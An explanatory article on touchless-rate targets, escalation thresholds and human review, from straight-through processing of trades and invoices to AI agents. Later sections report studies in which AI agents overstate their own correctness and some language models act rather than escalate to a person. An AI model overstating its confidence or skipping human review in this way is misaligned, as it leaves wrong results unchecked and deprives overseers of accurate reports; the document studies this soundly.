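# Touchless-Rate Targets and Human Review, from Straight-Through Processing to AI Agents

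## What are straight-through processing and the touchless rate?

Straight-through processing (STP) means that software takes a case from start to finish with no manual step. The case may be a bank payment, a share trade, a supplier's invoice or an insurance claim. The touchless rate is the share of cases processed this way. If a company receives 1,000 invoices in a month and pays 400 of them without anyone opening, correcting or approving them, its touchless rate is 40 percent. Bankers usually call the figure an STP rate, and software sellers often call it an automation rate.

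Managers have wanted higher touchless rates for decades because manual work takes time and adds to wage costs. Many firms now judge AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks) by similar figures. A higher rate means that people check fewer cases before the results take effect. Whether that is safe depends on how often the software is wrong in the unchecked cases, which the touchless rate doesn't measure.

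### The terms, with everyday cases

A standing order for rent is a simple example of straight-through processing (STP). The tenant gives the instruction once, and every month after that the bank's computers check the balance, debit the account, pass the payment through a clearing system and credit the landlord. The European Central Bank (ECB) defines STP in its *Payments and markets glossary* as automated end-to-end processing, including, where relevant, the confirmation, matching, clearing and settlement of orders. This definition covers both payments and share trades.

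An exception is a case that the system cannot complete under its rules and passes to a person. Suppose a company pays a foreign supplier and leaves out the receiving bank's code. The software cannot route the payment, so a clerk looks up the code and adds it.

Escalation is a broader term for an automated system or AI agent handing a case to a person instead of deciding it. The reason can be a broken rule or uncertainty about the answer. For example, when someone deposits a handwritten cheque by photographing it, the bank's software might read the amount as $1,100 when it could be $1,700. Such systems give each answer a confidence score, and any case that scores below a set level, the escalation threshold, goes to an employee. If the score is high enough, the deposit is a released case, meaning that the automated result takes effect without prior human review.

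Customer service has two measures of its own. The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without reaching a human agent, and the resolution rate is the share counted as solved by the AI. If a shopper asks a retailer's chatbot where a parcel is, receives a link to a tracking page that does not load, and closes the window, the conversation raises the containment rate but should not raise the resolution rate. The retailer rarely knows whether the shopper found the parcel, so chatbot sellers infer success by their own rules, and two sellers' resolution rates may not measure the same thing.

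### From share trades to invoices and claims

STP took hold in securities trading. When an investor buys shares, the exchange of shares for money, called settlement, happens some days after the trade. Until 1995 American practice allowed five business days between the two. In that time one side can go bankrupt or the price can move, a danger that an industry task force summed up in 1992 as "time equals risk". According to a 2004 consultation paper from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an SEC rule cut the gap to three days from June 1995, and the Securities Industry Association, a trade body, then planned for a gap of one day. In July 2002 the association made STP its main goal instead, on the ground that firms needed better automation before they could properly weigh up a shorter gap.

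In the early 2000s, after a broker carried out an order for a fund manager, the broker sent the details, the manager replied with how to divide the shares among funds, the broker confirmed each portion, and the manager affirmed that the confirmation was right. Each side had to wait for the other, and many firms re-typed the same data into several systems, which caused errors. According to the SEC, in the first half of 2003 brokers confirmed about 86 percent of roughly 700,000 trades a day on the day of the trade, while their customers affirmed only about 23 percent that day. Roughly 11 percent never passed through the central affirmation service, and brokers generally settled those by hand. The association's committee on the subject set out a touchless target: 100 percent of trades matched or affirmed on the trade date, with manual work kept for exceptions.

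Progress was slow. The trade article *SEC seeks to revive STP initiative* blamed the programme's loss of momentum on the September 2001 attacks and the slump in the financial industry. The Global Treasurer's *Basics of Efficiency and STP in Securities Processing* said STP had been a buzzword for many years with limited progress. Firms finished much of the work only when they faced a tighter deadline, which came on 28 May 2024 when American settlement moved to one business day after the trade. An SEC rule (2023) also requires firms that match trades centrally to have policies that promote STP and to file a yearly report on their progress. DTCC runs the main American clearing and settlement systems, and its *Central Matching Service Provider (“CMSP”) Annual Report* puts the share of trades affirmed by 9 p.m. on the trade date at about 95 to 96 percent through 2025.

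Banks took the same approach to payments. The Global Treasurer, in *Optimising efficiency* (2016), described the aim as automating everything from the start of a payment to settlement and reconciliation, so that nobody needs to step in after the payer gives the instruction. Accounts-payable departments, which receive, check and pay suppliers' invoices, adopted the idea too, as did insurers. For example, software can pay a driver's claim for a cracked windscreen without an adjuster if the policy is in force and the bill is under a limit. In the 2010s many firms bought robotic process automation, software that repeats a clerk's screen steps, such as opening a program and copying a field from one place to another. Firms didn't have to replace their old systems to use it, so they could automate almost any routine a clerk performed on a screen, including those with no built-in check on the result.

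### Three-way matching

Most touchless invoices in accounts payable depend on a check called three-way matching, which compares the invoice with two documents that the buyer's own staff have already created.

1. The purchasing department issues a purchase order for 50 chairs at $80 each, $4,000 in all, and gives it a number.
2. A van arrives. A warehouse worker counts the chairs and enters a goods receipt against that number. The count is 48.
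3. The supplier sends an invoice for 50 chairs at $80, quoting the order number.
4. The software reads the supplier's name, the order number, the quantity and the price from the invoice, and finds the order and the receipt.
5. It compares the invoiced price with the price on the order, and here they agree. It compares the invoiced quantity with the quantity received, and here 50 does not equal 48.
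6. The invoice becomes an exception. Someone in purchasing asks the supplier for a credit of $160, or finds out that the last two chairs came in another van.

If the warehouse had counted 50, the software would have posted the invoice to the accounts and scheduled the payment. Firms usually allow a tolerance, such as a price difference of one percent, so that a rounding error does not stop a payment. Ardent Partners, a research firm that surveys accounts-payable departments every year, describes the same process in *The State of ePayables 2025* (2025), in which an invoice with a purchase order that satisfies all the preset rules goes straight through to payment, and software routes the exceptions to whoever can settle them.

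Even when the invoice for those chairs is processed touchlessly, a buyer has already agreed the price and a warehouse worker has counted the delivery. "Touchless" describes only the invoice stage, which can run without people because human judgement went into the two earlier records.

Matching works as a check because its records come from different people with different interests. The supplier would like to charge for 50 chairs, but the warehouse worker has no reason to record chairs that did not come. If the buyer's staff and the supplier's staff each independently mistype one price in a hundred, both will be wrong on the same invoice about once in 10,000 cases, and even then the two wrong figures will seldom be identical. Nearly every slip therefore shows up as a mismatch. Matching a share trade likewise compares records from a broker and a fund manager. The SEC wanted this done on the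 trade date so that errors would come to light in time to be corrected before settlement.

Matching offers less protection when the records are not independent. Ardent Partners lists as a benefit of electronic invoicing that suppliers can "flip" a purchase order into an invoice, which avoids retyping. But a wrong price on the order is then copied to the invoice and passes the match. The touchless rate goes up, but the price check only compares a number with its own copy. The warehouse count is still an independent check on quantity.

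Some errors leave all three documents in agreement. A fraudster who persuades a clerk to change a supplier's bank details will receive a properly matched payment. *AP in 2026*, by Ardent's founder, Bartolini (2026), reports a survey of 194 managers and staff in accounts payable and related departments. It found that 41 percent of organisations had seen fraud increase over the year, 25 percent were not sure and 6 percent did not track it. Even when a fraudulent payment matches, though, the supplier who should have received it will eventually ask for the money.

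An insurance claim that depends on judgement has much less independent checking. For example, a householder may report water damage under a policy that covers burst pipes but excludes slow leaks. The insurer has the policy and the claim form, but neither is an independent record of what happened to the pipe. A householder whose claim is wrongly refused may assume the insurer knows best and not challenge it, and one who is wrongly paid has no reason to write in. Few exceptions are therefore some evidence that matched invoices are right, but for judged claims they show mainly that the software raised few flags. Applying a touchless target to judged claims removes the checks that made it fairly safe for invoices.

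### What the rate counts and what it leaves out

Scheer (2026), in conference slides on payables benchmarks, defines the STP rate as the number of invoices processed without manual intervention divided by total invoices. The invoice exception rate is the number of invoices with exceptions divided by the same total. The two rates need not add up to 100 percent, because an invoice can have no exceptions and still need a person to code it to a budget or approve it.

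Neither formula accounts for whether cases were handled correctly. Suppose two departments each receive 1,000 invoices a month and release 800 of them untouched, but one pays 8 of the 800 wrongly and the other pays 80 wrongly. Both report a touchless rate of 80 percent. The released-case error rate, the share of released cases that are wrong, is 1 percent for the first department and 10 percent for the second, and someone has to check the released invoices to find that out.

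The touchless rate also doesn't account for invoice value, so a $40 stationery bill counts the same as a $400,000 machine. It leaves out work done before the invoice arrives, such as correcting supplier records so that the match will succeed. It also leaves out work done afterwards, such as answering suppliers' inquiries, which takes up 29.4 percent of staff time on average among Bartolini's respondents.

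The saving, by contrast, is easy to price. Hypatos, which sells invoice automation, does the calculation in *What is a touchless rate in AP automation*. On 100,000 invoices a year, each percentage point is 1,000 manual touches, so at $6 per exception a ten-point rise saves $60,000 a year. Pricing the extra errors would require measuring them first, and the usual benchmarks don't. Bartolini publishes seven for the industry, none of which is a rate of wrong payments: cost per invoice, processing time, exception rate, straight-through rate, suppliers invoicing electronically, invoices tied to a purchase order, and staff time spent on inquiries.

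### How touchless are real invoices?

Bartolini collected the 2026 answers between March and May. On average, 38.3 percent of invoices went straight through, 19.9 percent were exceptions, and 65.4 percent were tied to a purchase order. People handled the 61.7 percent that did not go straight through. If none of the straight-through invoices were exceptions, people handled 41.8 percent of all invoices as a matter of routine. That share would be larger if the two groups overlap, and they may overlap a little. Bartolini lists software that resolves common exceptions without a person among the drivers of a lower exception rate, and some firms may count such invoices in both groups.

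Much of that routine work probably comes from the 34.6 percent of invoices that have no purchase order, such as those for legal fees, utilities, or catering booked by phone. Three-way matching has nothing to compare these invoices with, so a person usually has to confirm that the firm owes the money.

The 2025 edition makes an obvious comparison.

| | Ardent Partners, 2025 | Bartolini, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
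| Respondents | 204 | 194 |
| Invoices processed straight through | 35.4% | 38.3% |
| Invoice exception rate | 18.4% | 19.9% |
| Invoices tied to a purchase order | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Suppliers that invoice electronically | 57.4% | 45.7% |
| Days to process an invoice | 8.2 | 11.6 |
| Cost per invoice | $9.84 | $9.90 |
| Staff time on supplier inquiries | 21.9% | 29.4% |

The straight-through share rose by 2.9 points in a year, but this probably reflects a change in which companies answered rather than a trend. The share of suppliers that invoice electronically fell by almost 12 points, although suppliers do not go back to paper in large numbers, and average processing time grew by more than three days. With about 200 respondents each year, a change of a few points in any single row could come from the sample alone.

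Some figures in the 2025 edition also don't agree with each other. Ardent Partners splits its sample into a "best-in-class" top fifth and everyone else, and reports that 84.0 percent of invoices in the top group and 47.3 percent in the other are tied to a purchase order. Weighted by group size, these average about 55 percent, ten points below the reported overall figure of 65.4 percent. The same calculation for straight-through invoices gives about 33 percent, closer to the reported 35.4 percent. These figures are reliable for orders of magnitude but not much more precise than that.

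Ardent Partners' *AP Metrics that Matter in 2025* (2025) uses data from the firm's 2024 survey, so it can seem to conflict with the 2025 edition by giving different figures for the same year. A summary of Ardent's 2025 metrics by the software firm apexanalytix, which lists 32.6 percent of invoices as touchless and an exception rate of 14 percent, probably draws on the same older data. If so, the touchless share and the exception rate rose together across three consecutive surveys, which can happen only if the share of routine invoices, those that are neither touchless nor exceptions, shrank. Software would then be taking over the easy approvals while difficult invoices became more common, but this is a guess because the survey sample changed.

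The difference between companies looks more reliable than the changes between years. In 2025 the best-in-class group processed 51.0 percent of invoices straight through, compared with 29.0 percent for the others. Ardent Partners defines that group as the fifth of companies with the lowest costs and the shortest processing times, regardless of accuracy. Matching software alone does not seem to explain the lead. Seventy-one percent of the top group can match invoices against two or three documents, compared with 61 percent of the rest. The gap is much wider for the ability to process invoices straight through, which 72 percent of the top group and 29 percent of the rest have. The gap in purchase orders, 84.0 against 47.3 percent, is a more likely explanation, because ordering through a proper system creates a record that software can match invoices against.

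### How the denominator moves the number

A touchless rate depends on which cases are counted in the denominator, and that choice can affect the rate more than the software does. Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices in a month, and its software reads 900 of them correctly without any keying. Of the 1,000 invoices, 650 have purchase orders. Of those 650, 390 go to payment with no human touch, and a clerk opens another 160, finds nothing to change and passes them on. None of the 350 invoices without purchase orders goes to payment untouched.

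Over all cases, the touchless rate is 390 out of 1,000, or 39 percent, close to Bartolini's average. Over eligible cases, meaning invoices with a purchase order, it is 390 out of 650, or 60 percent. For the reading stage alone, it is 90 percent. If the department also counts as touchless the 160 invoices that the clerk reviewed but did not change, on the view that the review made no difference, the eligible rate rises to 550 out of 650, or about 85 percent. The same month's work gives four different rates, each correct under its own definition.

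The rate also depends on where the process is taken to start and end. Experian notes in *What does straight through processing (STP) mean to you* that each party to a payment sees its own part of the process. For a clearing house, STP begins when an instruction arrives from the payer's bank and ends when it has passed automatically to the beneficiary's bank. The clearing house's figure therefore does not reflect any later work by a clerk to identify which customer the money belongs to.

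DTCC's figures on trade affirmation show how the mix of cases affects an average. They measure how promptly the parties affirm trades, which is not the same as a touchless rate, but the mix affects both in the same way. Trades in what DTCC calls the prime broker flow make up about 60 percent of the volume, and the parties affirmed 98.65 percent of them on time in 2025. On one workflow that affirms matched trades automatically, the figure was 99.55 percent. For bilateral trades, where more foreign custodians and fund managers affirm without that automation, it ranged from 88 to 93 percent. If the rate for the remaining 40 percent of volume is 91 percent, the overall rate is about 95.6 percent, which is what DTCC reported for December. If the prime broker flow grew to 80 percent of volume, the overall rate would rise to about 97 percent without any improvement in either group. A company's touchless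 rate can rise for the same reason when it wins simpler customers or stops accepting difficult claims.

The vendor Hypatos claims touchless rates of 85 to 92 percent for its customers in complex settings with hundreds of invoice formats, more than double Bartolini's average. It warns that vendors who quote 90 to 95 percent may be counting only the reading stage, leaving out approval clicks, picking tidy sample documents, reporting their best customer, or treating an invoice as touchless when a person reviewed it and changed nothing. Its own strict definition allows no human action between an invoice's arrival and its posting to the accounts. For firms where the law or company policy requires approvals, it also offers a looser definition that ignores approvers' actions on invoices above a set value. Hypatos does not give the number of customers or invoices behind its 85 to 92 percent, or how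 many of the released invoices were wrong.

Part of the gap is surely real. Ardent Partners estimated in 2025 that a third of the market had no payables automation, and those companies pull the survey average down, while a vendor's figures describe firms that have bought the product and set it up. Practitioners' expectations differ just as widely. Scheer's slides define an "excellent" straight-through rate as 40 percent in one column and 85 percent in another. Whatever one makes of its own claim, Hypatos sensibly advises buyers to trust only a trial on their own documents, connected to their live accounting system and counted by the strict definition, and to ask which kinds of exception make up the remainder.

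## How does the escalation threshold set the touchless rate and the errors?

A department can raise its touchless rate in seconds by lowering the escalation threshold, whereas cleaning up supplier records or buying better software takes months. Fewer cases then go to people, but usually more of the released ones are wrong. How many more depends on what the confidence scores mean, and whether the change is worth it depends on what an error costs compared with a review.

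### From score to release

Hyperscience's *Transcription Models Overview*, a manual for software that reads forms and other documents, gives an example of how the threshold works. If a value, such as an invoice total, has a confidence score of 0.82 and the threshold is 0.80, the software accepts it without human review. If the threshold is 0.90, the software sends the value to a person.

According to Contract.fit's *The thresholds*, a manual for a similar product, a document goes straight through only if every field on it scores above the threshold for that field. If an invoice has ten fields and each clears its threshold 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all ten clear on only about 60 percent of invoices. At 98 percent per field, 82 percent of invoices go straight through, so a small change in the thresholds can change the touchless rate a lot.

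Contract.fit also gives its customers a chart, built from past documents, that plots the error rate against the degree of automation. Clicking on a point in the chart resets the thresholds to match it, so a manager can choose a touchless rate and get the thresholds that produce it. Hyperscience's customers instead set a target accuracy. The software then uses samples that people have checked to work out a threshold, which determines the automation rate. In an example from Hyperscience's *Transcription Accuracy and Automation*, a target of 99.5 percent accuracy gives 75 percent automation at first and 94 percent after the software has learned from more checked samples.

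Some products let the customer skip the comparison altogether. Tungsten Automation's *Improve processing efficiency*, a guide to invoice software, describes a verification setting called "Never", under which every document skips verification and the "zero-touch" rate is 100 percent regardless of document quality. Some administrators choose it for invoices that arrive as structured data files, where there is little to misread. Another setting stops only documents with doubtful values, so a firm with clean input can also reach 100 percent while keeping its error checks.

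### The cheapest threshold

Suppose that checking a case costs R, that a released error costs E, and that the software's answer is right with probability p. Releasing the case costs nothing if the answer is right and E if it is wrong, so on average it costs (1 − p) × E. Escalating costs R, assuming that the reviewer catches every error. Releasing is cheaper when

(1 − p) × E < R, which rearranges to p > 1 − R/E.

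The cost-minimising threshold is therefore 1 − R/E. If a review costs $5 and a released error costs $100, the threshold is 1 − 5/100, or 95 percent. A case that is 95 percent likely to be right has a 5 percent chance of costing $100 if released, which averages $5, the same as the review. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a lower threshold, q − R/E, when reviewers are right only with probability q.

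*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) attributes the rule to Chow, who published it in 1970. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for declining to answer, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − c. When c is 0.2, the system should answer whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. Scores therefore need to be accurate mainly around the threshold. A system that gives a score of 99 percent to cases it gets right 97 percent of the time is miscalibrated, but with a threshold of 95 percent it still correctly releases those cases.

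The threshold depends only on the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. With a $5 review, it is 75 percent if an error costs $20 and 99.5 percent if an error costs $1,000. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied content moderation, where software decides whether posts and videos break a platform's rules. They estimated that a review costs about 0.64 times as much as a missed error, which by the formula gives a threshold of only 36 percent. At that ratio, some answers that are probably wrong cost less to release than to check. The researchers based the cost of an error on the customers a business would lose, so harm to people who see a violent video counts only if it drives customers away.

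The cost of an error also varies between cases. If a review costs $5 and paying a bill wrongly loses the whole amount, the break-even threshold is 87.5 percent for a $40 stationery bill and about 99.999 percent for a $400,000 machine. A single threshold would be too strict for the stationery or far too loose for the machine. Hyperscience and Contract.fit both let customers set stricter standards for important fields, such as an account number, but these settings do not account for the size of the payment.

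### A worked example

Suppose software handles 10,000 cases a month and gives each a calibrated score, so that it is right on 90 percent of the cases it scores at 90 percent. It is right on 99.5 percent of 5,000 easy cases, 97 percent of another 1,500, 90 percent of another 1,500, and 70 percent of the remaining 2,000. A review costs $5 and a released error costs $100, as before. The table shows what happens as the department releases more of the caseload, starting with the cases the software is most likely to get right.

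| Cases released | Touchless rate | Errors released | Released-case error rate | Review cost | Error cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | – | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| 99.5% group only | 50% | 25 | 0.5% | $25,000 | $2,500 | $27,500 |
| 99.5% and 97% groups | 65% | 70 | 1.1% | $17,500 | $7,000 | $24,500 |
| All but the 70% group | 80% | 220 | 2.75% | $10,000 | $22,000 | $32,000 |
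| All | 100% | 820 | 8.2% | $0 | $82,000 | $82,000 |

The threshold of 95 percent releases the first two groups. The touchless rate is 65 percent, 70 errors get through, and the total cost is $24,500, the lowest in the table. If management sets a touchless target of 80 percent, the department also has to release the 1,500 cases that are right 90 percent of the time. Review costs fall from $17,500 to $10,000, but the number of errors more than triples and their cost rises from $7,000 to $22,000. The total cost rises to $32,000.

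The average error rate can hide the loss from releasing too many cases. The 95 percent threshold applies to each case, and at 80 percent touchless, 97.25 percent of released cases are right only because the 5,000 easy cases pull the average up. The 1,500 added cases cost an average of $10 each to release but $5 each to review.

An accuracy target can go wrong in the same way if it applies to released cases as a whole. With a target of 98 percent, the department could add 750 of the 90 percent cases to the 6,500 it already releases and still meet the target, while losing $5 on each added case.

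A target of 80 percent could be right if an error cost less than $50 or a review cost more than $10, because releasing the 90 percent group would then save money. It could also be right if the software improved on those cases. If the software got 96 percent of them right, the department could release them at the old threshold, errors would total 130, and the total cost would fall to $23,000. The same 80 percent touchless rate can therefore cost $32,000 if the department lowers the threshold or $23,000 if the software improves.

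### Scores that separate cases well

The software could also release more cases without getting more answers right if its scores better separated right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it gives all 3,000 cases in the 97 percent and 90 percent groups a score of 93.5 percent, their average accuracy. Those scores are calibrated, but all 3,000 cases go to people, so the touchless rate is 50 percent instead of 65 and the total cost is $27,500. At the extreme, the software could give every case a score of 91.8 percent, the share of all 10,000 answers that are right. Those scores would also be calibrated, but every case would go to a person.

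To test the effect of a better score, Bachar and colleagues trained a small second model to predict whether a language model's moderation decision was right. It used the probabilities behind the language model's answer, its stated confidence and whether it had reported a lack of evidence or an unclear rule. They compared this score with simpler ones, such as the gap in probability between the model's two likeliest answers. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on a set of text comments, a simpler score sent 331 decisions to people and the trained score sent 148. Judging by the published costs, both appear to have caught about 100 of the 150 errors in the test. The trained score raised the touchless rate from 63 to 84 percent with hardly any more errors getting through.

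The trained score saves less money than the paper reports. The paper gives a cost of $38 with the trained score, compared with $127 for releasing everything, but its formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, because it leaves out the cost of the error and then subtracts it again. If each saving is counted once, the costs are about $123 for the trained score, $127 for releasing everything and $219 for the simpler score. When a review costs almost two-thirds as much as an error, even well-targeted review saves little, and poorly targeted review costs more than no review.

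### When the score is too high

The formula assumes that a score of 95 percent means a 95 percent chance of being right. In *Act or Escalate*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that scores that are all too high by the same amount have the same effect as lowering the threshold by that amount, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. In the worked example, scores six points too high would put the 90 percent group at 96 percent. The system would release those 1,500 cases with the threshold still set at 95 percent, resulting in the same 220 errors and $32,000 cost as the 80 percent target. Scores three points too low would put the 97 percent group at 94 percent, so the system would send those cases to people and the touchless rate would fall to 50 percent.

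Vendors warn that their confidence scores are not probabilities. Hyperscience's manual says that fields with a score of 0.8726 are not 87 percent accurate, and its chart of checked results links a score of 0.96 to about 99.74 percent accuracy. UiPath's *Training high performing models*, a guide to another document-reading product, says the score is closer to a measure of how familiar the input is from training and is fairly weakly linked to correctness. Some of UiPath's models almost always give scores between 0.9 and 1, while others spread them much more widely, so a threshold that suits one model can be wrong for another. UiPath tells customers to reassess their thresholds after a major change to a model. If a firm upgrades its software but keeps the old threshold, its touchless rate may change for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

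UiPath recommends catching errors with business rules first, such as checking that net amount plus tax equals the total, and using confidence scores only as a last resort. Three-way matching is another such rule. Cases that depend on judgement often have no such rule, so they rely more on confidence scores.

Hyperscience converts its scores into accuracy figures using values that people have checked. It requires at least 5,000 checked records for text on standard forms and 2,000 for most other kinds of field before it sets thresholds this way. The accuracy figure can still mislead when it combines blank and filled-in fields. In the manual's example, the software handles 500 blank fields perfectly and reads 490 of 500 filled-in fields correctly, so its combined accuracy is 99 percent but its accuracy on the filled-in fields is only 98 percent. Hyperscience has a setting that applies the target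 to each group separately.

AI agents that rate their own work can be much further off. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, 2026) gave coding agents 100 software tasks that each required changes to several files, then had an agent built on the same model inspect each result and estimate the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex agents estimated 73 percent on average when the true rate was 35 percent, Gemini 3 Pro agents estimated 77 percent when it was 22, and Claude Opus 4.5 agents estimated 61 percent when it was 27. A system that accepted work automatically based on these estimates would have released many failures.

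Correcting the averages would not have helped much, because the estimates barely separated successes from failures. Kaddour and colleagues measured separation on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect, and the three models scored 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. Rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates made them almost perfectly calibrated on average, but it did not change their order. Most of the rescaled estimates would have been near the true success rate of 35 percent, so any reasonable threshold would have sent nearly all the work to people.

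Telling the agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. It also seemed to improve separation for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, although with only 100 tasks the improvement could be due to chance. These models date from before February 2026, and newer ones may give better estimates. Still, the experiment shows that a high score from an agent isn't enough reason to skip review until someone has compared its scores with real outcomes.

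### The thresholds of language models

A language model working as an agent may have no threshold setting. At each step it either acts or asks a person, and its training determines how readily it asks. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju worked out the implicit thresholds of eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. They used records of human decisions: whether hotel guests kept or cancelled their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan application, whether crowd-workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A fifth set, of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a side check, and the models escalated most of those cases.

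In each test, the model first predicted a human decision from a case and a hint of known reliability, for example that a lender had approved 91 percent of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers then showed the model its prediction and asked it to either act on that prediction or escalate. They repeated this with hints of different reliability and plotted how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They defined the implicit threshold as the accuracy at which a model escalates half the time.

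Every model escalated less as the accuracy rose, but the implicit thresholds ran from 53 percent to over 100 percent. A threshold over 100 percent means that the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if the hint were always right. (The paper's introduction links a low threshold with a preference for escalating, but in its formula and results a model with a low threshold acts more often.) The last three columns of the table show what each implicit threshold would do to the invented caseload of 10,000 if the model knew each group's accuracy and applied its threshold as a sharp cut-off. Real models switch more gradually from escalating to acting, so these columns are only a rough guide.

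| Model | Implicit threshold | Touchless rate | Errors released | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 100% | 820 | $82,000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 100% | 820 | $82,000 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 80% | 220 | $32,000 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 80% | 220 | $32,000 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 65% | 70 | $24,500 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 65% | 70 | $24,500 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | 0% | 0 | $50,000 |
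| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | 0% | 0 | $50,000 |

Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. In this example, a firm that replaced GPT-5-nano with the larger GPT-5-mini would see its touchless rate rise from 65 to 100 percent, with almost twelve times as many errors, even though nobody had decided to cut review. None of the eight thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models in these tests had no information about what an error or a review would cost.

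DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints, so a model's escalation rate depended on its own estimate of its accuracy. They inferred this self-estimate by finding the hint reliability that had produced the same escalation rate. They compared it with actual accuracy in 304 pairs of model and test condition, and the model was overconfident in 201 of them (66 percent). GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80 percent, close to its actual accuracy of 78 percent, but in individual conditions its self-estimate ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments. The method assumes that a model treats its own doubts the same way as a doubtful hint, which is hard to confirm. "Accuracy" here also means agreement with the recorded human decision, so a model that disagreed with a bad lending decision would count as wrong.

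The researchers next told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, so the best threshold was 75 percent. They also let the models reason for longer before deciding. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice between acting and escalating.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost ratio in the prompt | 63.9% | 75.8% |
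| Longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change alone made much difference for Qwen3.5-9B. With longer reasoning, the model predicted more accurately but also escalated less, so it acted too often. GPT-5-mini improved with the cost ratio alone. Even with both changes, Qwen3.5-9B made the more expensive choice in 21 percent of cases and GPT-5-mini in 13 percent, so a firm can't set an agent's threshold just by writing the costs into its instructions.

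Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, did much better. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result was above 1. The model then made the right choice in nearly every test, including those on film ratings, which the training had left out. But the hint supplied the accuracy, which is the one number that is hard to know. Without the hint, the model made up an accuracy figure, typically between 75 and 85 percent and usually too high, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it made the right choice only 48 to 68 percent of the time. Fine-tuning taught the model to apply the formula but not to estimate its own accuracy, which it would have to do for invoices and insurance claims because they come without an accuracy figure.

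### More attempts at the same threshold

An agent can also revise an answer that scores below the threshold. In one common arrangement, one model writes the answer and another, the verifier, scores it and gives feedback for the revision. The case goes to a person only if the score is still too low after a set number of attempts. Each extra attempt gives the case another chance to pass.

Cho and Sun (2026) prove in Proposition 1 of *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* that, in such systems, lowering the threshold or allowing more attempts never lowers the automation rate, but can raise or lower the error rate among released cases. The automation rate cannot fall because a looser rule releases every case that a stricter rule releases, and perhaps some more. For example, any case that reaches a score of 0.95 within three attempts also reaches 0.90 within five.

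An extra attempt can raise or lower the error rate, depending on the cases it adds. Suppose a system has released 400 answers and 8 of them, or 2 percent, are wrong. Another attempt releases 100 more. If 10 of those are wrong, the error rate rises to 18 out of 500, or 3.6 percent. If none are wrong, it falls to 1.6 percent. The number of wrong answers released never falls, because the first 400 have already gone out.

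Changing the threshold can also change which answer the system releases for a case. Cho and Sun's proof uses an invented example of three tasks with three attempts each, in which the second answer is always wrong and the others are always right. With a threshold of 1/4, one task passes on each attempt, so one of the three released answers is wrong. With a threshold of 1/2, two tasks pass on the second attempt, so two of the three are wrong. With a threshold of 3/4, every task waits for the third attempt and all the answers are right. The automation rate is 100 percent at all three thresholds, but raising the threshold from 1/4 to 1/2 doubles the errors.

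This is consistent with the worked example, in which lowering the threshold always raised the error rate, because each case there had a single answer and a calibrated score, so a lower threshold could only add cases that were more likely to be wrong. Cho and Sun don't assume the verifier's scores are calibrated. When they ran a real system on difficult questions about financial reports, allowing a second attempt at a threshold of 0.90 raised the automation rate from 31.71 to 62.87 percent and the error rate among released cases from 13.46 to 14.44 percent. At the maximum threshold of 1.00, going from one attempt to ten raised the automation rate from 2.17 to 18.29 percent and lowered the error rate from 6.25 to 1.48 percent, although the 6.25 percent comes from only about 32 released answers, two of them wrong.

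A firm can therefore raise its touchless rate by allowing more attempts, without changing the threshold, but it cannot tell from either number whether the released answers have got better or worse. Cho and Sun's method for choosing the threshold and the number of attempts relies on experts checking a sample of the answers the system would release.

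## How can a target for the rate lead to less human review?

Checking a sample of released answers takes experts' time and doesn't raise the touchless rate, so a manager with a target for the rate but none for errors has a reason to skip the checks. The manager also has a reason to release cases that people should review, because each release raises the rate whether or not the software handled the case correctly.

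### Measures that become targets

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put the idea in its popular form in 1997, writing, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In Ardent Partners' survey, companies with higher touchless rates also tied far more of their invoices to purchase orders, so a high rate is a fair sign of orderly purchasing. But if head office demands a rate of 80 percent, departments can reach it by lowering a threshold, and a high rate is then no longer a good sign of orderly purchasing.

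The American psychologist Donald Campbell warned in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that relying on a number for decisions also tends to distort the process the number is meant to monitor. A touchless target can therefore both make the rate less informative and weaken the checks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when this is likely to happen. In their model an employer cannot see effort directly and a worker has several tasks. The employer sees noisy signals of the results, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each signal. In the main version of the model, the worker's cost depends only on total effort. With two tasks, and signals that equal effort plus random error, the worker chooses the efforts t₁ and t₂ to make

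a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

as large as possible, where a₁ and a₂ are the pay rates and C is the cost of effort. If the employer can't measure the second task, a₂ is zero. Moving an hour from the second task to the first then adds a₁ to the worker's pay and costs nothing, so the worker moves every hour.

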